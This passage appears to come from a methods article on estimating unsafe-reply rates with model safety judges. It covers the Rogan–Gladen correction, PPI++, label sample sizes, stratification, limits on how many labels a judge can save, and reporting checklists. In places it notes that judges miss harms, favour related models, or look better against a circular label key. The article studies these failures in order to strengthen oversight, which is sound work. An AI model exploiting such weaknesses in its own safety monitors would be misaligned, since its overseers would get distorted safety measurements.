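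The Rogan–Gladen correction still gives 5.1%, because it uses separate error rates for safe and unsafe items. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason, since developers often collect labelled examples in advance and reuse them. But the judge's error rates must be the same on the labelled examples as in real use. If the collected harms are more blatant than those in real use, the judge will catch a larger share of them, and the corrected rate will be too low.

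*A Coin Flip for Safety* labels only what the judge flags. This does not meet the requirements of either method, because such labels can correct a score for false alarms but not for harms the judge missed.

The labels also have to be correct, and human errors don't necessarily cancel out. Suppose 1% of replies are unsafe, and labellers recognise 90% of those but wrongly mark 1% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 replies, they label 90 + 99 = 189 as unsafe, nearly double the true number. A larger sample would only make the wrong estimate look more certain. If labellers see the judge's verdicts and adopt some of its mistakes, the measured difference between their labels and the judge's shrinks.

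Lee and colleagues treat human labels as the truth and assume that a set procedure has resolved any disagreements. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) points out that if the majority of crowdworkers differs from the intended standard, their labels need correcting in the same way as a model judge's. A developer could correct them by having a more careful group of adjudicators relabel a random part of the sample.

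### How many labels a developer needs

For a simple random sample, the number of labels needed to estimate a rate θ within a margin *d* at 95% confidence is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,\theta(1-\theta)}{d^2}$$

For a rate of 10% and a margin of 3 points, the required sample size is 3.84 × 0.09 ÷ 0.0009, or about 384. The size of the full test set hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it.

| True rate | Margin of error | Labels needed |
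|---|---|---|
| 10% | ±3 points | 384 |
| 10% | ±1 point | 3,457 |
| 1% | ±0.5 points | 1,521 |
| 0.1% | ±0.05 points | 15,351 |

The last two rows have the same precision relative to the rate, but measuring the rarer harm takes ten times as many labels. If none of 384 replies is harmful, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.8%. Sensitivity is harder to estimate because only the unsafe replies count towards it. A random sample of 1,000 replies with a harm rate of 1% contains about ten unsafe replies, so an estimated sensitivity of 60% would have a margin of error of about 30 percentage points.

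Dividing the harms into categories leaves even fewer examples of each. If 51 unsafe replies are spread over 16 categories, the number in AprielGuard's taxonomy, each category has about three examples on average. A Rogan–Gladen correction for 16 categories plus "safe" would also need 272 separate rates of mistaking one label for another. Prediction-powered inference needs only one average difference per category, but each still depends on very few examples. If a developer reports 16 independent 95% intervals, the chance that at least one misses the true value is 56%. Bringing that chance down to 5% requires wider intervals, and narrowing them to their original width takes about 2.3 times as many labels.

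Stratified sampling uses the labels more efficiently. The developer divides the items into groups, called strata, draws a random sample from each and weights each group's unsafe rate by the group's share of all items. The number of labels for a group should be proportional to that share multiplied by $\sqrt{\theta_j(1-\theta_j)}$, where $\theta_j$ is the group's unsafe rate.

In the example, the judge's verdict divides the replies into two strata, flagged and passed. About 76% of the flagged replies are unsafe, compared with 2.1% of the passed ones. The rule assigns about 110 of the 1,000 labels to flagged replies and 890 to passed ones, which gives a margin of just under 1 point. Most labels go to the passed replies because they make up 96% of the total and the few unsafe ones among them account for most of the uncertainty.

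Another model can help if it makes different mistakes from the judge, but not if it is a related model that misses the same harms. Suppose an unrelated model flags a tenth of the passed replies, and that tenth contains 150 of the 203 harms that the judge missed per 10,000 replies. Treating the flagged replies as a third stratum reduces the margin to about 0.7 points.

Grouping answers before sampling can make the estimate less accurate if the labels are badly divided among the groups. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) grouped GPT-5.5's answers to a difficult multiple-choice test by the model's stated confidence, then estimated its accuracy from 200 labels. The typical error was 2.5 points when each group received labels in proportion to its size and 4.6 points when every group received the same number. The calculated error for a simple random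 sample was about 2.8 points. Stated confidence was often badly calibrated, but this doesn't bias the estimate, because confidence only determines the groups.

When labels are very scarce, a developer can also restrict the judge's error rates to a plausible range. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate that range from the labelled sample. Combining this with stratification reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative they tested. The method reduces random variation but adds some bias, so a range based on a circular key could make the result worse.

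### Why a judge can't replace most of the labels

Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model under test, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many judge verdicts a developer collects.

Let *b* be the share of the model's replies that are safe, and *A* the share that the judge labels correctly. The theorem applies when 0.5 ≤ *A* ≤ *b*. A judge that passed every reply would have accuracy *b*, so the theorem covers judges that are right at least half the time but no more often than that one. If 2% of a model's replies are unsafe, a judge meets this condition if it is wrong on 2% to 50% of replies. Many safety judges probably meet it when they grade well-behaved models.

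The first part of the proof concerns ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct labels. The Cramér–Rao bound, a standard result in statistics, sets a minimum variance for any unbiased estimate. Dorner and colleagues show that PPI++ with the best λ reaches this minimum. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, a labelled sample can be worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times as many human labels alone. In other words, the judge can save at most a share ρ² of the labels.

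The second part shows that ρ² can't exceed one half when *A* ≤ *b*. Once *A* and *b* are fixed, ρ depends only on how the judge's mistakes divide between missed harms and false alarms. For an accurate judge, ρ² is highest when *A* equals *b* and every mistake is a false alarm. Then ρ² = (2*b* − 1) ÷ (2*b*), which stays below one half but approaches it as *b* approaches 1. The table shows three judges for a set of 1,000 replies, of which 100 are unsafe. Each judge is wrong on 100 of the 1,000.

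| The judge's 100 mistakes | Labels saved at most |
|---|---|
| 100 false alarms | 44% |
| 50 false alarms and 50 missed harms | 20% |
| 100 missed harms | 0% |

All three agree with the correct labels 90% of the time, so an agreement rate alone doesn't show how useful a judge is.

The limit assumes a yes-or-no score and labels drawn uniformly at random. Stratified sampling can in principle exceed it, but when Dorner and colleagues treated the 57 subjects of a multiple-choice test as strata, a judge rarely saved more than half the labels in any subject. A judge that is more accurate than the model can save more. If it makes half as many mistakes as the model, prediction-powered inference can save at most three quarters of the labels. This could happen where judging is much easier than the task, for example when a safety judge can see a record of what an agent really did.

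Actual savings are often well below the limit. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68.34% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbots. If wins and errors were evenly balanced, ρ² would be about 0.13, so using GPT-5.2 as a judge could save at most 13% of the labels. Replacing it with a panel may not raise ρ by much, because the votes Kohli measured were correlated.

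The Rogan–Gladen correction has a stricter requirement. With randomly drawn labels, it is more precise than human labels alone only if ρ² is above one half, so it never helps under the theorem's conditions. Choi and colleagues let the developer choose the mix of right and wrong answers to label, which favours the correction. Even so, it saved labels for only 6 of 56 combinations of judge and model on one test and for none on another. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but correcting its verdicts took four times as many labels as measuring GPT-5.5 directly. These figures don't include the cost of running the judge.

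### Reporting a corrected score

Recent papers agree that a raw judge score needs a correction and a confidence interval, but they recommend different corrections. Lee and colleagues favour Rogan–Gladen because it allows the mix of labels in the calibration set to differ from that in the test set, while Chen and colleagues favour PPI++ because it is more precise. The choice depends mainly on how the developer obtained the labels. PPI++ is better if they come from a fresh random sample of the model's own outputs. Using such a sample is also safer when the judge may be related to the model.

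*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what can happen when a developer reuses one set of labels for several models. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen2.5 7B. Raw verdicts from a Mistral judge put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates put it 33.0 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge distinguished right from wrong answers much less well for Gemma (*J* = 0.09) than for Qwen (*J* = 0.38), so one correction couldn't fit both. PPI++ with separate labels for each model put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points rather than 4.8. A judge that is lenient towards related models would also have different error rates for different models.

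Fiedler therefore recommends reporting:

- whether the score is raw or corrected, and by which method
- whether it measures one model or compares several
- how many labels the correction used, and whether models shared them
- confidence intervals, and which sources of uncertainty they include
- the judge's sensitivity, specificity and *J*
- the difference in *J* between compared models

If *J* is low or differs between models, the developer should make a weaker claim instead of picking the method with the most favourable result.

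This checklist doesn't cover who produced the labels. A report on safety data should also include who the labellers were, whether they saw the judge's verdicts or the planned labels, how the developer drew the sample and how well the labellers agreed with each other. Without that information, a circular key can make the diagnostics look better. In the example with 4% of replies flagged, the judge's *J* is 0.59 against correct labels and 0.94 against the related key.
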